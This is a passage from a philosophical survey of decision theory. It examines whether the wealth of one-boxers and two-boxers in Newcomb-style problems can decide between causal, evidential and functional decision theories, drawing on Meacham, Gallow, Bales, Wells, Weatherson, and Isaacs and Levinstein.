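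A fair test of decision theories needs restrictions. Greene assumes the agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited computing power, and he excludes problems that reward or punish people for following a particular theory, much as Yudkowsky did when he defended Omega as fair. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have found no fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, but they admit fairness is hard to define. For example, someone could punish every player who does the same thing as a copy of an FDT follower. The punishment depends only on behavior, but FDT followers would always receive it and other people might not.

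Greene finds it odd to regard rationality as a hindrance, and he thinks it must be one if we judge acts by their own effects. A causal decision theorist can accept his results about which theory leaves people richest, but she denies that the best act must be the one the most successful theory recommends. Greene needs that principle to get from his experiment to one-boxing.

His test also starts only when the agent can adopt a theory, so if the predictor made its forecast before she was born, her theory can't have influenced it. Greene says that an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced the agent, not her rationality. FDT still recommends one-boxing in that case if the forecast depends on the same function as her choice.

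### Binding and the argument from riches

Followers of EDT have an excuse for doing badly with transparent boxes, because before looking they would have bound themselves to take one box if they could. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne suggested in 2004 that a theory isn't at fault when it leads to disaster only for people who can't bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, calls this the Binding Principle and shows that it alters the "why ain'cha rich?" argument.

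Two-boxers often answer that argument with problems in which followers of EDT end up poorer. Meacham discusses the transparent boxes and a betting case from Frank Arntzenius. In the betting case, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. A follower of CDT ignores the announcement, bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to finish $7 ahead. A follower of EDT always bets on the Red Sox, because that bet wins more if she is told she will win and loses less if she is told she will lose. She can expect to finish $7 behind.

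Under the Binding Principle, neither case counts against EDT. An EDT follower who could bind herself would commit to one-boxing before she saw the boxes, and to betting on the Yankees before she heard the announcement. The principle doesn't protect CDT in the same way if the predictor in Newcomb's problem made its forecast before the player was born. A CDT follower can't influence that forecast by binding herself, so she takes both boxes and ends up poor even though she can bind herself. A two-boxer who appeals to the principle therefore loses her best counterexamples to EDT, and the argument from riches favors EDT again.

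Meacham rejects the principle. An agent who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different problem. Doing well in that problem doesn't excuse bad advice in the original. He notes that omniscience would also be useful, but we don't overlook a theory's bad advice to people who lack it. The excuse would work if no theory could do better without binding, but some can. He therefore counts the bad results against both EDT and CDT, so the argument from riches can't favor EDT over CDT.

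Meacham offers "cohesive decision theory" as an example of a theory that does better. Under it, an agent should act as she would have bound herself to act, whether or not she ever had the chance. She ranks complete policies, each of which specifies an act for every possible decision problem, using the credences she started with or the ones she should have had before any evidence. She then does what the best policy specifies for the problem she faces, so her act is judged by the policy it belongs to. In the evidential version, she should one-box even when she can see the million, which he lists among its counterintuitive consequences.

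Greene argues that the evidential version would also give the wrong advice about the smoking lesion, and he doubts that the causal version reliably recommends one-boxing even in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor made its forecast at noon on July 1, 2017. An agent who binds herself to one-box helps cause the million only if she does so before then, and an agent with no evidence doesn't know the date. Even with a nearly perfect predictor, the causal version recommends one-boxing only if she thinks it at least 0.1% likely that noon on July 1 is still to come, and it is hard to say what probability she should give it. Greene suggests that FDT, which Soares developed with Yudkowsky and with Ben Levinstein, might avoid the difficulty because it doesn't depend on when the prediction was made. FDT would still need the missing account of what depends on a function's output.

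## When the credit due to an act depends on choosing it

Two-boxing adds $1,000 whether the opaque box is full or empty, so a two-boxer can say how much credit her decision deserves without knowing the prediction. In other problems, an act adds money in one state and loses it in another, and choosing the act is evidence about which state the agent is in. If causal credit is a general standard of success, it has to cover those problems too.

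Gallow uses a dialogue to look for such a standard. Erica, the one-boxer, says that making money is the whole point of the game, and she asks Chloe, the two-boxer, what connection there is between choosing rationally and getting rich. Chloe thinks it would be too drastic to deny any connection. She makes four proposals and gives up the first three.

Both women imagine a long run in which a player faces the same choice over and over. Erica considers a choice irrational if people who choose the alternative average more in their long run than you do in yours. Chloe thinks this is unfair to two-boxers, because the one-boxers' long run has more millions in it.

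### One long run for both acts

Chloe first proposes comparing both acts in the long run that the person choosing should expect. A choice is irrational if the alternative would have brought more in that run. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing brings $1,000 more in either player's long run, so one-boxing is irrational and two-boxing is not.

Erica replies with a game in which the player opens either a black door or a white one. A predictor that is right 80% of the time has put $100 behind whichever door it expects her to leave closed. Whichever door she opens, she finds the money 20% of the time and averages $20, when the other door would have averaged $80. The first proposal therefore makes both choices irrational. William Harper, one of the founders of CDT, accepted in 1986 that there is no rational choice in such a case, but Chloe thinks there must be one.

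She remembers that whenever she leaned towards one door, the other looked better, and that this stopped only when she was equally likely to open either. Her second proposal therefore evaluates strategies, which may assign each act a probability. A strategy is irrational if, given where its user should expect the money to be in the long run, another strategy would bring more. Someone who always opens the black door would do better by always opening the white one. Someone who opens each door half the time should expect the money to be behind each door half the time. Chloe calculates that every strategy would then bring $50, so hers passes.

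Erica finds a mistake in this. Chloe would average $50 only if her picks had nothing to do with where the money was. But the rules forbid coins and dice, so something in her brain determines each pick, and the predictor has scanned her brain. It still predicts 80% of her picks correctly, so she averages $20. Always opening the white door would bring $50 in the same run, so the second proposal makes every strategy irrational, including hers.

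The second proposal gets that $50 from an odd comparison between a predictable player and an unpredictable one. If the money is behind the white door half the time, the predictor would be right only half the time about a player who always opened that door.

### Pretending to be unpredictable

Chloe's third proposal treats both players as unpredictable. It still assumes that the money is evenly divided in the long run, but ignores any connection between a player's picks and the money. Opening each door half the time then earns $50, as does every other strategy. When there are only two acts, the strategies that pass are the equilibria of a theory by Brian Skyrms, in which an agent adjusts how likely she is to choose each act until she has no reason to adjust further.

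Erica tests the proposal with a game in which the player takes one of two envelopes, X or Y. Y always holds $20. A predictor that is right 90% of the time has left X empty if it predicted that the player would take X, and has put $100 in X if it predicted that the player would take Y.

| | X is empty | X holds $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking X | $0 | $100 |
| Taking Y | $20 | $20 |

The third proposal recommends taking X seven-eighths of the time. X then holds the $100 in 20% of cases, so it would be worth $20 on average, the same as Y, if the player's picks were unrelated to its contents. But they are related, and the strategy's actual average is much lower:

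7/8 × 0.1 × $100 + 1/8 × $20 = $8.75 + $2.50 = $11.25

Erica takes Y every time, gets $20, and asks Chloe why she isn't rich. Chloe starts to say that she did as well as anyone could have in her long run, but Erica points out that taking Y would have earned Chloe $20 every time in that run. Chloe did as well as possible only if nobody could predict her, which she knows is false, so she gives up the proposal.

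Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar complaint about CDT in general, that its followers imagine a predictor known to be perfect failing at exactly the moment of the current choice. Erica's objection is narrower. A causal decision theorist can imagine a mistaken forecast to ask what an act adds. The third proposal goes further and judges how well a player does by what would happen if the predictor never worked.

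### Expected loss

Chloe now stops looking for a single long run in which to compare people. Her fourth proposal measures how far each act falls short of the alternative in its own long run, and then compares the shortfalls:

Expected loss of A = what the alternative would bring, on average, in the long run you should expect if you choose A, minus what A brings you in that run

Choosing A is irrational if the alternative has a lower expected loss. A negative loss is a gain.

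| | Average it brings | Average the alternative would bring | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $900,000 | $901,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-boxing | $101,000 | $100,000 | −$1,000 |
| Either door | $20 | $80 | $60 |
| Taking X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Taking Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

One-boxing is still irrational. The player may now open either door, because she loses $60 whichever she opens and Chloe objects only to losing money needlessly. In the envelope game, the player must take X, although people who take X average $10 and people who take Y get $20.

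We can also write expected loss in terms of causal contribution. With B as the alternative:

Expected loss of A = −1 × the sum, over all states K, of Pr(K | A) × [V(A, K) − V(B, K)]

The part in square brackets is A's causal contribution in a single state, and the weights are EDT's. Taking X contributes −$20 if X is empty and $80 if it is full. Someone who takes X should be 90% confident that it is empty, so she should expect a contribution of 0.9 × (−$20) + 0.1 × $80 = −$10. Her choice doesn't change what taking X contributes in either state, but it is evidence about which state she is in, and so about how much credit the choice deserves.

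In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow argues for combining the two theories in this way. An act can be evidence about how good things already are and about how much the act itself will improve them. Gallow thinks EDT is wrong to take account of the first kind of evidence and ordinary CDT is wrong to ignore the second.

Gallow's example is a traveler who must go to Aleppo or Damascus. Death is waiting in the city he predicted she would choose. He predicts Damascus too often, so he is there 90% of the time if she goes to Damascus, but in Aleppo only 60% of the time if she goes to Aleppo. Under ordinary CDT, she should go to Aleppo as long as she is less than 80% sure that she will. Once she decides to go there, she should switch to Damascus, and then switch back. Gallow objects that she could have foreseen what she would learn from her decision, and should have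 taken it into account from the start. If she minimizes expected loss, she should choose Aleppo however sure she is that she will go there. Going to Aleppo gives her a 40% chance of surviving, when Damascus would have given her 60%. Going to Damascus gives her a 10% chance, when Aleppo would have given her 90%.

EDT gives the same advice, since 40% is better than 10%. In the envelope game, however, the act with the smaller loss leaves people poorer.

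### Wealth created and wealth held

Erica calls the advice to take X silly and repeats her question about riches. Chloe answers that the question assumes that rational people get rich. On her view, a person's rationality shows in the wealth her choices create, not the wealth she ends up with. Over the long run, X held an average of $90 for Erica, but she left with $20, so she squandered $70. For Chloe, X held an average of only $10 and Y held $20, so she squandered $10.

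Chloe compares this with inherited fortunes. She doesn't take Donald Trump's wealth as evidence that he invests wisely, because she thinks he inherited most of it. To judge his investments, she would want to know how rich he would have been if he had chosen differently.

Erica suggests measuring what a choice earns by how much the chooser's fortune changes. Hers went up by $1,000,000 and Chloe's by $1,000. Chloe replies with a version of the problem much like Joyce's story of Rachel and Irene, in which the million, if there is one, is already in the player's bank account and she decides only whether to take the $1,000. Erica agrees that nothing important has changed and that she would still refuse. But refusing now leaves her fortune as it was, while taking the $1,000 adds to Chloe's, so on Erica's measure Chloe earns more. If the two versions are alike, Erica's measure can't be right. If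 we instead compare what each player has with what she would have had by choosing otherwise, Chloe earns $1,000 and Erica loses $1,000 in both versions.

The bank account example defeats Erica's suggestion about changes in fortune, but not her original standard of how much people have at the end, which favors one-boxing in both versions. The comparison with heirs isn't decisive either, because how an heir invests is usually no evidence of how much he inherited, while a player's refusal of the $1,000 is strong evidence that the million is in her account.

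Chloe's talk of creating wealth also seems too generous in the envelope game. Someone who takes X creates none by Chloe's own measure, since she does $10 worse on average than she would have with Y. She also lacks the two-boxer's best excuse. A two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 can say that taking one box would have left her with nothing. Someone who takes X and finds it empty could have had $20. She can say only that, if she had taken Y, she would have had reason to expect a larger loss. One can find the two-boxer's excuse convincing and this one weak.

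### Credit for the long run

Erica can also reply that she gave up the $1,000 to get the million. One-boxing gives her a long run with the million in nine cases out of ten, while two-boxing gives Chloe a run with it in one out of ten, and a better run is surely worth $1,000.

Chloe asks how one-boxing could give anyone a long run of millions. Since a player's choice in one round doesn't affect the forecast for the next, the predictor could have made all its forecasts before the first round. In that case, Erica's long run of millions was already settled before she gave up her first $1,000. If choices did affect later forecasts, Chloe would reconsider two-boxing, but the players would no longer be facing the original choice.

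Erica agrees that leaving the money behind didn't cause the millions to be there, but says it is evidence that they are there, and that this is enough to attribute them to her choice. Chloe finds this hard to understand, and they go home without either persuading the other.

Chloe has shown that one-boxing doesn't cause the richer run, but Erica's rule of attribution doesn't require it to. Chloe's final proposal also makes it harder for her to dismiss the rule. She now recommends X partly because choosing X is evidence that it is empty, which would make the loss only $20, while choosing Y is evidence that X is full, which would make the loss $80. She doesn't cause X to be empty, any more than Erica causes the opaque box to be full. Erica can therefore ask why a choice may count as evidence about the size of a loss but not about the amount of money available.

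Gallow answers that only what an act adds, not what was already there, counts in its favor. But in the envelope game, the contents of X determine how much each act adds, and the player doesn't control them. Gallow therefore needs a separate premise that a choice deserves credit only for what it adds, and Erica rejects that premise.

### Four families of causal theory

Other causal decision theorists don't all accept Chloe's final standard. Weatherson argues that "causal decision theory" now names a family of views. They agree that if one of two acts is better whatever the predictor foresaw, it is the right choice. They disagree when each act would be the better one if the predictor had foreseen it. Suppose an almost perfect predictor has forecast whether a player will choose Up or Down:

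| | Predictor foresaw Up | Predictor foresaw Down |
|---|---|---|
| Up | $6 | $5 |
| Down | $0 | $8 |

Weatherson finds four verdicts on problems of this kind. Frank Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson agree with EDT and recommend Down, because people who choose Down nearly always get $8, while people who choose Up nearly always get $6. Ralph Wedgwood, Abelard Podgorski, David Barnett and Gallow compare the row totals, $11 for Up and $8 for Down, and recommend Up. This is the same as choosing the option with the lower expected loss, because Up gains $6 over Down when the predictor foresaw Up, while Down gains only $3 over Up when it foresaw Down. Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco allow either choice. For Joyce, the answer depends on how likely the player thinks each choice is when she starts to deliberate. By the ordinary causal formula, Up is better if she is more than one-third confident that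 she will choose it.

In the door and envelope games, each act looks worse to someone who has chosen it, and causal theorists disagree about such cases too. Gallow and Barnett would take X. Spencer's 2021 theory, as Gallow roughly summarizes it in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, implies that the player should take Y, because $20 is more than $10. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (2012), Joyce argues that an agent can rationally choose what she knows she will regret, as long as she maximizes ordinary causal expected utility on all her evidence.

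Spencer (2023), in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, objects that minimizing expected loss can forbid an act the agent knows is her best. Gallow illustrates the objection with Amelia, who must take one of two envelopes. Her fairy godfather predicted which she would take. If he predicted the first, he put $1 in it, and if he predicted the second, he put $2 in it. She is certain he was right. Suppose she knows she will take the first. She then knows that it holds $1 and that the second is empty. But the first envelope's expected loss is −$1 and the second's is −$2, so Chloe's standard requires her to take the second.

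Gallow accepts this result and replies that ordinary CDT has the same problem. Suppose the $2 is changed to $100 and the chooser is 99% sure he will take the $1 envelope. The $1 envelope is worth $0.99 to him and the other is worth $1, so CDT recommends the other. If being 99% sure is enough for him to know what he will do, he knows that the other envelope is empty. Gallow concludes that we should give up the principle. He says it can be sensible to buy insurance even if you know you won't need it.

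He may be right about the principle, but Amelia's case shows how far the final standard is from the two-boxer's original reply, which compared both acts in a single state. The first envelope is worth $1 more in the state Amelia is in, but Chloe's standard counts against it a gain that the other envelope would bring in a different state. Chloe began by objecting to comparisons between one person's long run and another's, but her final proposal makes such comparisons again, using losses instead of totals.

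With more than two acts, the standard can conflict with dominance. Gallow discusses a game of Spencer and Wells's in which the player points at one of two boxes and gets what is in it. The predictor has put $100 in the box it expects her not to point at. It is always right if she points with her left hand, but right only half the time if she points with her right, and using her right hand also costs her a small fee. Whatever it predicted, pointing at a given box with her left hand gets her slightly more than pointing at it with her right. But players who use their left hand always get nothing, while those who use their right average $50 minus the fee. Gallow's full theory recommends the right hand. This doesn't threaten two-boxing, since a dominated act never has the lower expected loss when there are only two acts. But a two-boxer who adopts the theory can't defend her choice by saying that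 we should never choose a dominated act.

There is some reason to think expected loss is a natural measure, since several philosophers have arrived at it or something close to it. Pruss (2025), for example, proposed a standard on his blog and then found that it was equivalent to Barnett's. But expected loss is at best one natural way of extending the two-boxer's rule, "Credit a decision with what it causes." That rule gives a definite figure in Newcomb's problem because two-boxing adds the same amount in every state. Where the amount varies, the rule doesn't determine which states to weigh or how heavily, and people who accept it recommend different acts.

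So a two-boxer can't claim that her way of crediting decisions is what everyone means by success, or that it always identifies a winning decision. She can still defend two-boxing, because all four families recommend it. The disagreement doesn't help one-boxers much either, since EDT and FDT recommend different choices when the boxes are transparent.

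## Whether comparing fortunes can settle the matter

One-boxers and two-boxers agree on how much money each ends up with, but they credit decisions by different rules. The philosopher Adam Bales argued in 2018 that comparing the money can't settle the dispute even if we ignore credit, because we can't tell whether the comparison is fair until we know what a decision makes a difference to, and the two sides disagree about that.

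Other defenders of CDT describe problems in which followers of EDT foreseeably end up poorer, and ask whether one-boxers are willing to count those losses against EDT, as they count two-boxers' losses against CDT.

### Black buttons and blonde buttons

Bales imagines a group of people, half with black hair and half with blonde, who all know their own hair color. Each presses one of two buttons, labeled "black" and "blonde". A black-haired person who presses "black" gets $1,000,000, and a blonde person who presses "blonde" gets $100. Anyone who presses the button that doesn't match their hair gets nothing.

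Suppose that 99% of each half press the matching button. People who pressed "black" then average $990,000, and people who pressed "blonde" average $99. But the blonde people would have been foolish to press "black", since they would have got nothing.

The comparison misleads because black-haired people had a better offer. Bales therefore proposes that how well people do reflects how rationally they chose only if their circumstances are the same in everything except their decisions and whatever those decisions make a difference to. The button comparison doesn't meet this condition, because the groups differ in hair color, which no one's decision makes a difference to.

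He means the condition to be neutral. People on both sides can agree that rational choice has to do with making a difference, as when we tell a friend not to bother with something because it won't make a difference. But on a causal reading, an act makes a difference to something by making it more likely to happen, while on an evidential reading, it makes a difference to whatever it is evidence for.

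On the causal reading, a player's choice makes no difference to what is in the opaque box. Most one-boxers found a full box and most two-boxers an empty one, so the comparison is unfair because their circumstances differ in a way the condition forbids. On the evidential reading, the choice does make a difference to the contents, so the contents may differ and the comparison meets the condition. The button comparison doesn't meet it on either reading, since pressing a button neither changes people's hair color nor tells them anything about it that they don't already know.

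So the argument from riches works only for someone who already reads "makes a difference" evidentially and has therefore already rejected CDT. Bales thinks an argument for CDT can go wrong in the same way. A two-boxer also assumes her conclusion if she says that we should care about the difference our acts make and then assumes that the difference must be causal. He calls the result a deadlock, much as Lewis called it a standoff.

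The deadlock weakens the one-boxers' case more than the two-boxers'. One-boxers offered their greater winnings as proof that two-boxers choose badly, and two-boxers need only show that the winnings don't prove this.

### Three crates

Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden tried in 2016 to find an argument from riches that avoids the deadlock. In their example, the player may take only one of three crates, which Houdini, a perfect predictor, has filled based on which one he predicted the player would take. The amounts below illustrate the pattern their argument needs.

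| | Houdini foresaw A | Houdini foresaw B | Houdini foresaw C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crate A | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Crate B | $1,001,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Crate C | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |

They argue that a rational follower of CDT who knows herself well will take C:

1. B never holds less than A, and it holds more if Houdini foresaw A. So she won't take A.
2. Since she is sure she won't take A, she is sure Houdini didn't foresee it. In the two remaining columns, C never holds less than B, and it holds more if he foresaw B. So she won't take B.
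3. Only C is left, so she expects to take it, and she does.

She leaves with nothing, while people who take A leave with $1,000,000. Hare and Hedden conclude that a rational person would not take C, and that CDT is therefore false.

They think this case differs from Newcomb's problem, where each side can point to a comparison that it wins. Someone who takes C finds all three crates empty and would have got nothing from any of them. C and A therefore tie on a causal comparison, and A wins by $1,000,000 on an evidential one, so nothing seems to count in favor of C.

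Bales replies that the deadlock never depended on each side having a comparison that favors it. Hare and Hedden need to show that people who take C did worse than they could have. On the causal reading, they didn't, so the argument works only if we reject that reading at the start. Wells thinks his objection to the original argument also applies to the crates case.

Bales grants for the sake of argument that CDT leads to C. One can question this, because once the player is sure that she will take C, the causal formula values all three crates at $0, so CDT permits C but does not require it. Even so, a player who takes C has a weaker defense than the two-boxer. She can say that no other crate would have earned her more, but she can't say, as the two-boxer can, that her choice earned her an extra $1,000.

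### Good news and bad news about baseball

Frank Arntzenius used his baseball bets to turn the argument against EDT. In his view, followers of CDT always bet on the Yankees and get richer, while followers of EDT heed the predictor's announcements, always bet on the Red Sox, and get poorer.

In *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"* (2011), Ahmed and Price argue that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on Michael Dummett's work on when it makes sense to believe that an effect can precede its cause. They also argue that Arntzenius averages over the wrong set of bets, which we can see by separating the bets according to what the predictor announced.

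| | Hears "you will win" | Hears "you will lose" | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bets on the Yankees | Gains $1, in 90% of games | Loses $2, in 10% of games | Gains $0.70 |
| Always bets on the Red Sox | Gains $2, in 10% of games | Loses $1, in 90% of games | Loses $0.70 |

Whichever announcement a bettor hears, she does $1 better by betting on the Red Sox. The follower of EDT ends up poorer only because she hears bad news more often. The two-boxer has a very similar excuse. She also does better in each column of the payoff table, but ends up poorer because she is usually in the worse column. One difference is that the bettor knows which column she is in before she chooses.

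Ahmed relies on that difference. Schwarz reports him as saying that an outcome is foreseeable, in the relevant sense, only if the agent can foresee it from the evidence she has when she chooses. Someone who has heard that she will win can foresee a larger gain from betting on the Red Sox, so EDT has not led her to a foreseeably worse option.

Schwarz accepts that this solves EDT's problem, but asks why we should judge a decision rule by what is foreseeable in that sense. Doing so means judging acts by their evidential expected utility, which assumes EDT, as did the version of the argument that Wells rejected. Nor are the statistics enough on their own, though the argument from riches looked persuasive because it seemed to need nothing else. Schwarz points out that people who fly first class are mostly rich too, and that nobody should buy a first-class ticket to become rich.

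Wells raises a further problem for Arntzenius. A follower of CDT can't count on always betting on the Yankees, so her 70 cents a game is not guaranteed. Suppose she hears that she will lose. CDT recommends the Yankees only if she is more than two-thirds confident that they will win. But if she expects to bet on them and knows she will lose, she should expect them to lose. CDT then recommends the Red Sox, and once she expects to bet on the Red Sox, it recommends the Yankees again.

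### Paying not to look

To find a better case against EDT, Wells begins with a variant of Newcomb's problem that he calls Viewcomb. The player may look inside the opaque box before she chooses. She has to pay a fee to choose without looking.

A follower of CDT looks and takes both boxes. A follower of EDT knows that she would also take both if she looked, as she does when the boxes are transparent, but that she will take only one if she doesn't look. Looking is therefore bad news, and she will pay up to $900,000 − $101,000 = $799,000 to avoid it.

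Two-boxers can't use the case to argue that their theory makes people richer, although it seems odd to pay so much to remain ignorant. If the fee is less than $799,000, followers of EDT still leave with more on average than followers of CDT. Someone who looks and then takes only the opaque box, even when she sees that it is empty, does better than either group, because she averages $900,000 and pays no fee. Wells calls this person's theory insane and thinks her wealth shows only that the predictor favors people like her.

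### Newcomb Coin Toss

Wells wants a game in which a follower of EDT again pays to avoid information but no predictor decides who gets the better offer. He starts from his game with Watson and Dudley, in which a fair coin toss determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. Dudley foolishly pays $3,000 for a box he could have for free.

He then adds a light. After the coin toss determines what is in the box, a predictor forecasts whether the player will buy it, and the light depends on both the contents and the forecast.

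| Chance that the light is on | Predictor foresaw buying | Predictor foresaw taking it for free |
|---|---|---|
| The box contains the check | 50% | 100% |
| The box contains the invoice | 0% | 50% |

The player may look at the light before she chooses, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Suppose that the predictor is perfect and that a follower of EDT sees that the light is on. If she buys the box, the predictor foresaw that she would, and the light would be off if the box held an invoice, so it must contain the check. If she takes the box for free, the chance of the check is two-thirds, because with that forecast the light is on half the time even when the box holds an invoice. If the light is off, the same reasoning gives a one-third chance of the check if she buys the box and no chance if she takes it for free.

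| | Value of buying | Value of taking it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 = $2,667 |
| Light off | 1/3 × $3,000 − 2/3 × $7,000 = −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

EDT recommends buying in both rows. Before she looks, though, her choice tells her nothing about the contents, because a fair coin settled them. At that point she values the two acts as follows:

Buying: 0.5 × $3,000 − 0.5 × $7,000 = −$2,000

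Taking it for free: 0.5 × $6,000 − 0.5 × $4,000 = $1,000

She hopes she will take the box for free, but she knows she will buy it if she looks at the light. Paying the fee and then taking the box for free is worth $1,000 − $2,000 = −$1,000, which is better than −$2,000, so she pays.

A follower of CDT will take the box for free whether or not she looks, because doing so leaves her $3,000 better off whatever it contains. She keeps the $2,000 and gains $1,000 a round on average, while the follower of EDT loses $1,000. These averages depend on the fair coin and not on the predictor's accuracy, as long as the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to favor buying. Wells calculates that with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, EDT still favors buying by about $200, whether the light is on or off.

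Wells thinks wealth is a good guide to rationality here because everyone has the same chance of finding the check. He argues that followers of CDT do better because CDT gives rational advice and EDT does not. This is compatible with Lewis's proof, which concerned a predictor who rewards a particular choice in advance, whereas no choice earns a better box in Newcomb Coin Toss.

A follower of EDT may say that she loses only because she can't commit in advance. If she could commit to looking at the light and then taking the box for free, she would, and she would earn as much as anyone. Wells answers that followers of CDT can't commit in advance either, so this inability can't explain why EDT's followers do worse.

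### Whether the players start out equal

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed (2020) denies that Wells has found a problem in which followers of EDT do worse than followers of CDT with the same opportunities. He derives four possible problems from Wells's example and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. He also describes a case in which, he says, followers of CDT do worse with the same opportunities.

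According to Weatherson, Ahmed objects that the players are not in equivalent situations when they decide whether to pay. One knows that she will follow EDT later, and the other knows that she will follow CDT. They therefore have different evidence about what will happen if they look, so we can't compare them. Isaacs and Levinstein attack EDT in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024) but side with Ahmed on this.

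Weatherson again replies that one-boxers and two-boxers also have different credences about the opaque box. If such a difference makes a comparison unfair, the original argument against two-boxers is unfair too.

Ahmed's complaint is stronger than that reply suggests. The follower of EDT pays the fee, which CDT would also recommend to anyone who expected to buy the box after looking. Then she takes the box for free, as CDT also recommends. A causal decision theorist can't fault either decision, given what the follower believes about herself. Her losses come from what she would have done if she had looked, which is a fact about her type, not about any decision she makes. Two-boxers separate a person's type from her decisions when they explain their own losses, so they should be careful about blaming the EDT follower's losses on her decisions.

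The cases do differ in one way that helps Wells. The agent could have gained $1,000 a round by looking at the light and then taking the box for free, and only her theory kept her from doing so. In Newcomb's problem, nothing that most two-boxers could have done after the prediction would have brought them the million.

### A payoff that changes the winner

Weatherson describes a case in which nobody pays to avoid information. One player, Chooser, sees how a fair coin landed and then says "Up" or "Down". The other, Demon, hears this and guesses how the coin landed. Demon wants only to guess correctly, and has already predicted, almost infallibly, what Chooser would say after heads and after tails. Chooser's payoffs, in utility, are as follows.

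| Coin | Chooser says | Demon guesses right | Demon guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 28 | 40 |
| Tails | Down | 44 | 0 |

After heads, any sensible Chooser says "Up", which brings at least 40 instead of nothing. Demon knows this. The theories differ only on what Chooser should say after tails.

If Demon predicted "Up" after tails as well, he learns nothing about the coin from hearing "Up", or from hearing "Down", which he didn't expect after either result, so he guesses at random. Chooser then averages (28 + 40) / 2 = 34 by saying "Up" and (44 + 0) / 2 = 22 by saying "Down". If Demon predicted "Down" after tails, he takes "Up" to mean heads and "Down" to mean tails, so Chooser gets 40 for "Up" and 44 for "Down".

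| After tails | Demon predicted "Up" | Demon predicted "Down" |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser says "Up" | 34 | 40 |
| Chooser says "Down" | 22 | 44 |

Since Demon's predictions are nearly always right, a follower of EDT compares 34 for "Up" with 44 for "Down" and says "Down". Gallow has Chloe adopt a theory on which rationality shows in the wealth a person creates, and this theory recommends "Up". Saying "Up" gains Chooser 12 if Demon foresaw it, while saying "Down" gains only 4 if he foresaw that.

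| | Average after heads | Average after tails | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows EDT | 40 | 44 | 42 |
| Follows Gallow's theory | 220 | 34 | 127 |

Followers of EDT end up with about a third as much as followers of Gallow's theory. But followers of EDT do better after tails, which is the only time the two groups say different things. They do worse after heads, when both groups say "Up", because Demon knows that followers of EDT say "Up" only after heads. Followers of Gallow's theory always say "Up", so Demon has to guess, and they collect the 400 half the time.

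Weatherson then replaces that payoff of 400 with a variable, *x*. Followers of EDT still average 42, while followers of Gallow's theory average (108 + *x*) / 4, so followers of EDT are ahead whenever *x* is less than 60. With *x* at 20, Gallow's followers average 32. But as long as *x* is above zero, everyone still says "Up" after heads, and followers of neither theory consider *x* when deciding what to say after tails. Lowering *x* from 400 to 20 therefore reverses which group is richer, even though *x* has no bearing on the disputed choice.

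Ahmed's complaint about unequal evidence is harder to make here. All players know that they would say "Up" after heads, and that Demon knows this. After tails, followers of EDT and followers of Gallow's theory do expect Demon to have made different predictions. But Newcomb's problem contains the same kind of difference, so an advocate of EDT can't object to the difference here without giving up the argument from riches.

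The advocate can also respond by comparing only players who have seen the same side of the coin. Among players who saw tails, those who said "Down" average 44 and those who said "Up" average 34, as EDT predicts. But this is the comparison Schwarz objected to, in which we judge acts by their evidential expected utility. It therefore assumes EDT, whereas the ranking by total fortunes depends on *x*.

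Weatherson concludes that followers of EDT can't coherently use the argument from riches. He does not claim to have refuted EDT or shown that Gallow's theory is right, since that theory's followers end up poorer in Newcomb's problem. He also leaves open whether FDT's defenders can use the argument. A person who chooses a whole strategy in advance has good reason to care about *x*, because her plan for tails affects what she can expect after heads.

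### Paying for better news

Isaacs and Levinstein think that none of these problems shows clearly what is wrong with EDT. They want to support Lewis's charge that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", and they don't think Newcomb's problem can support it, because FDT also recommends one-boxing, but for reasons other than getting good news.

In their case, captors hold John and toss a fair coin. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns which, he spends two rounds in a cell, and a light flashes in each round. After heads, each flash has a 90% chance of being green. After tails, each has a 90% chance of being red. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash will be red. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he will make the same decision every time he sees red. He now sees a red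 light.

Paying can't affect the coin. But if John pays now, he probably also pays whenever he sees red in the other round, and in that case he may have rigged this red light. A rigged light is no evidence about the coin, so if he pays, the red light gives him less reason to worry about the coin.

How much less depends partly on disputed views about how to reason when one can't tell two moments apart. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the dispute by adding a second coin, which makes one round's light bright and the other's dim, so John never has the same experience twice. If he sees a dim red light, his credence that the captors will torture him should be 90% if he doesn't pay and about 87% if he does. EDT therefore recommends paying, provided he minds torture far more than losing a dollar. CDT and FDT recommend keeping the money.

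The following figures come from applying their probabilities to 2,000 prisoners who always pay and 2,000 who never do.

| | Torture victims | Prisoners who see a dim red light | Torture victims among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 1,000 | 1,090 | 945 (87%) |
| Never pay | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 (90%) |

The captors torture 1,000 people in each group. Paying only causes 90 more prisoners to see a dim red light, half of whom will go free. As Isaacs and Levinstein put it, payers "dilute the significance of the bad news". They compare this to paying a company that forecasts migraines to add some false alarms, so that each alarm is less worrying.

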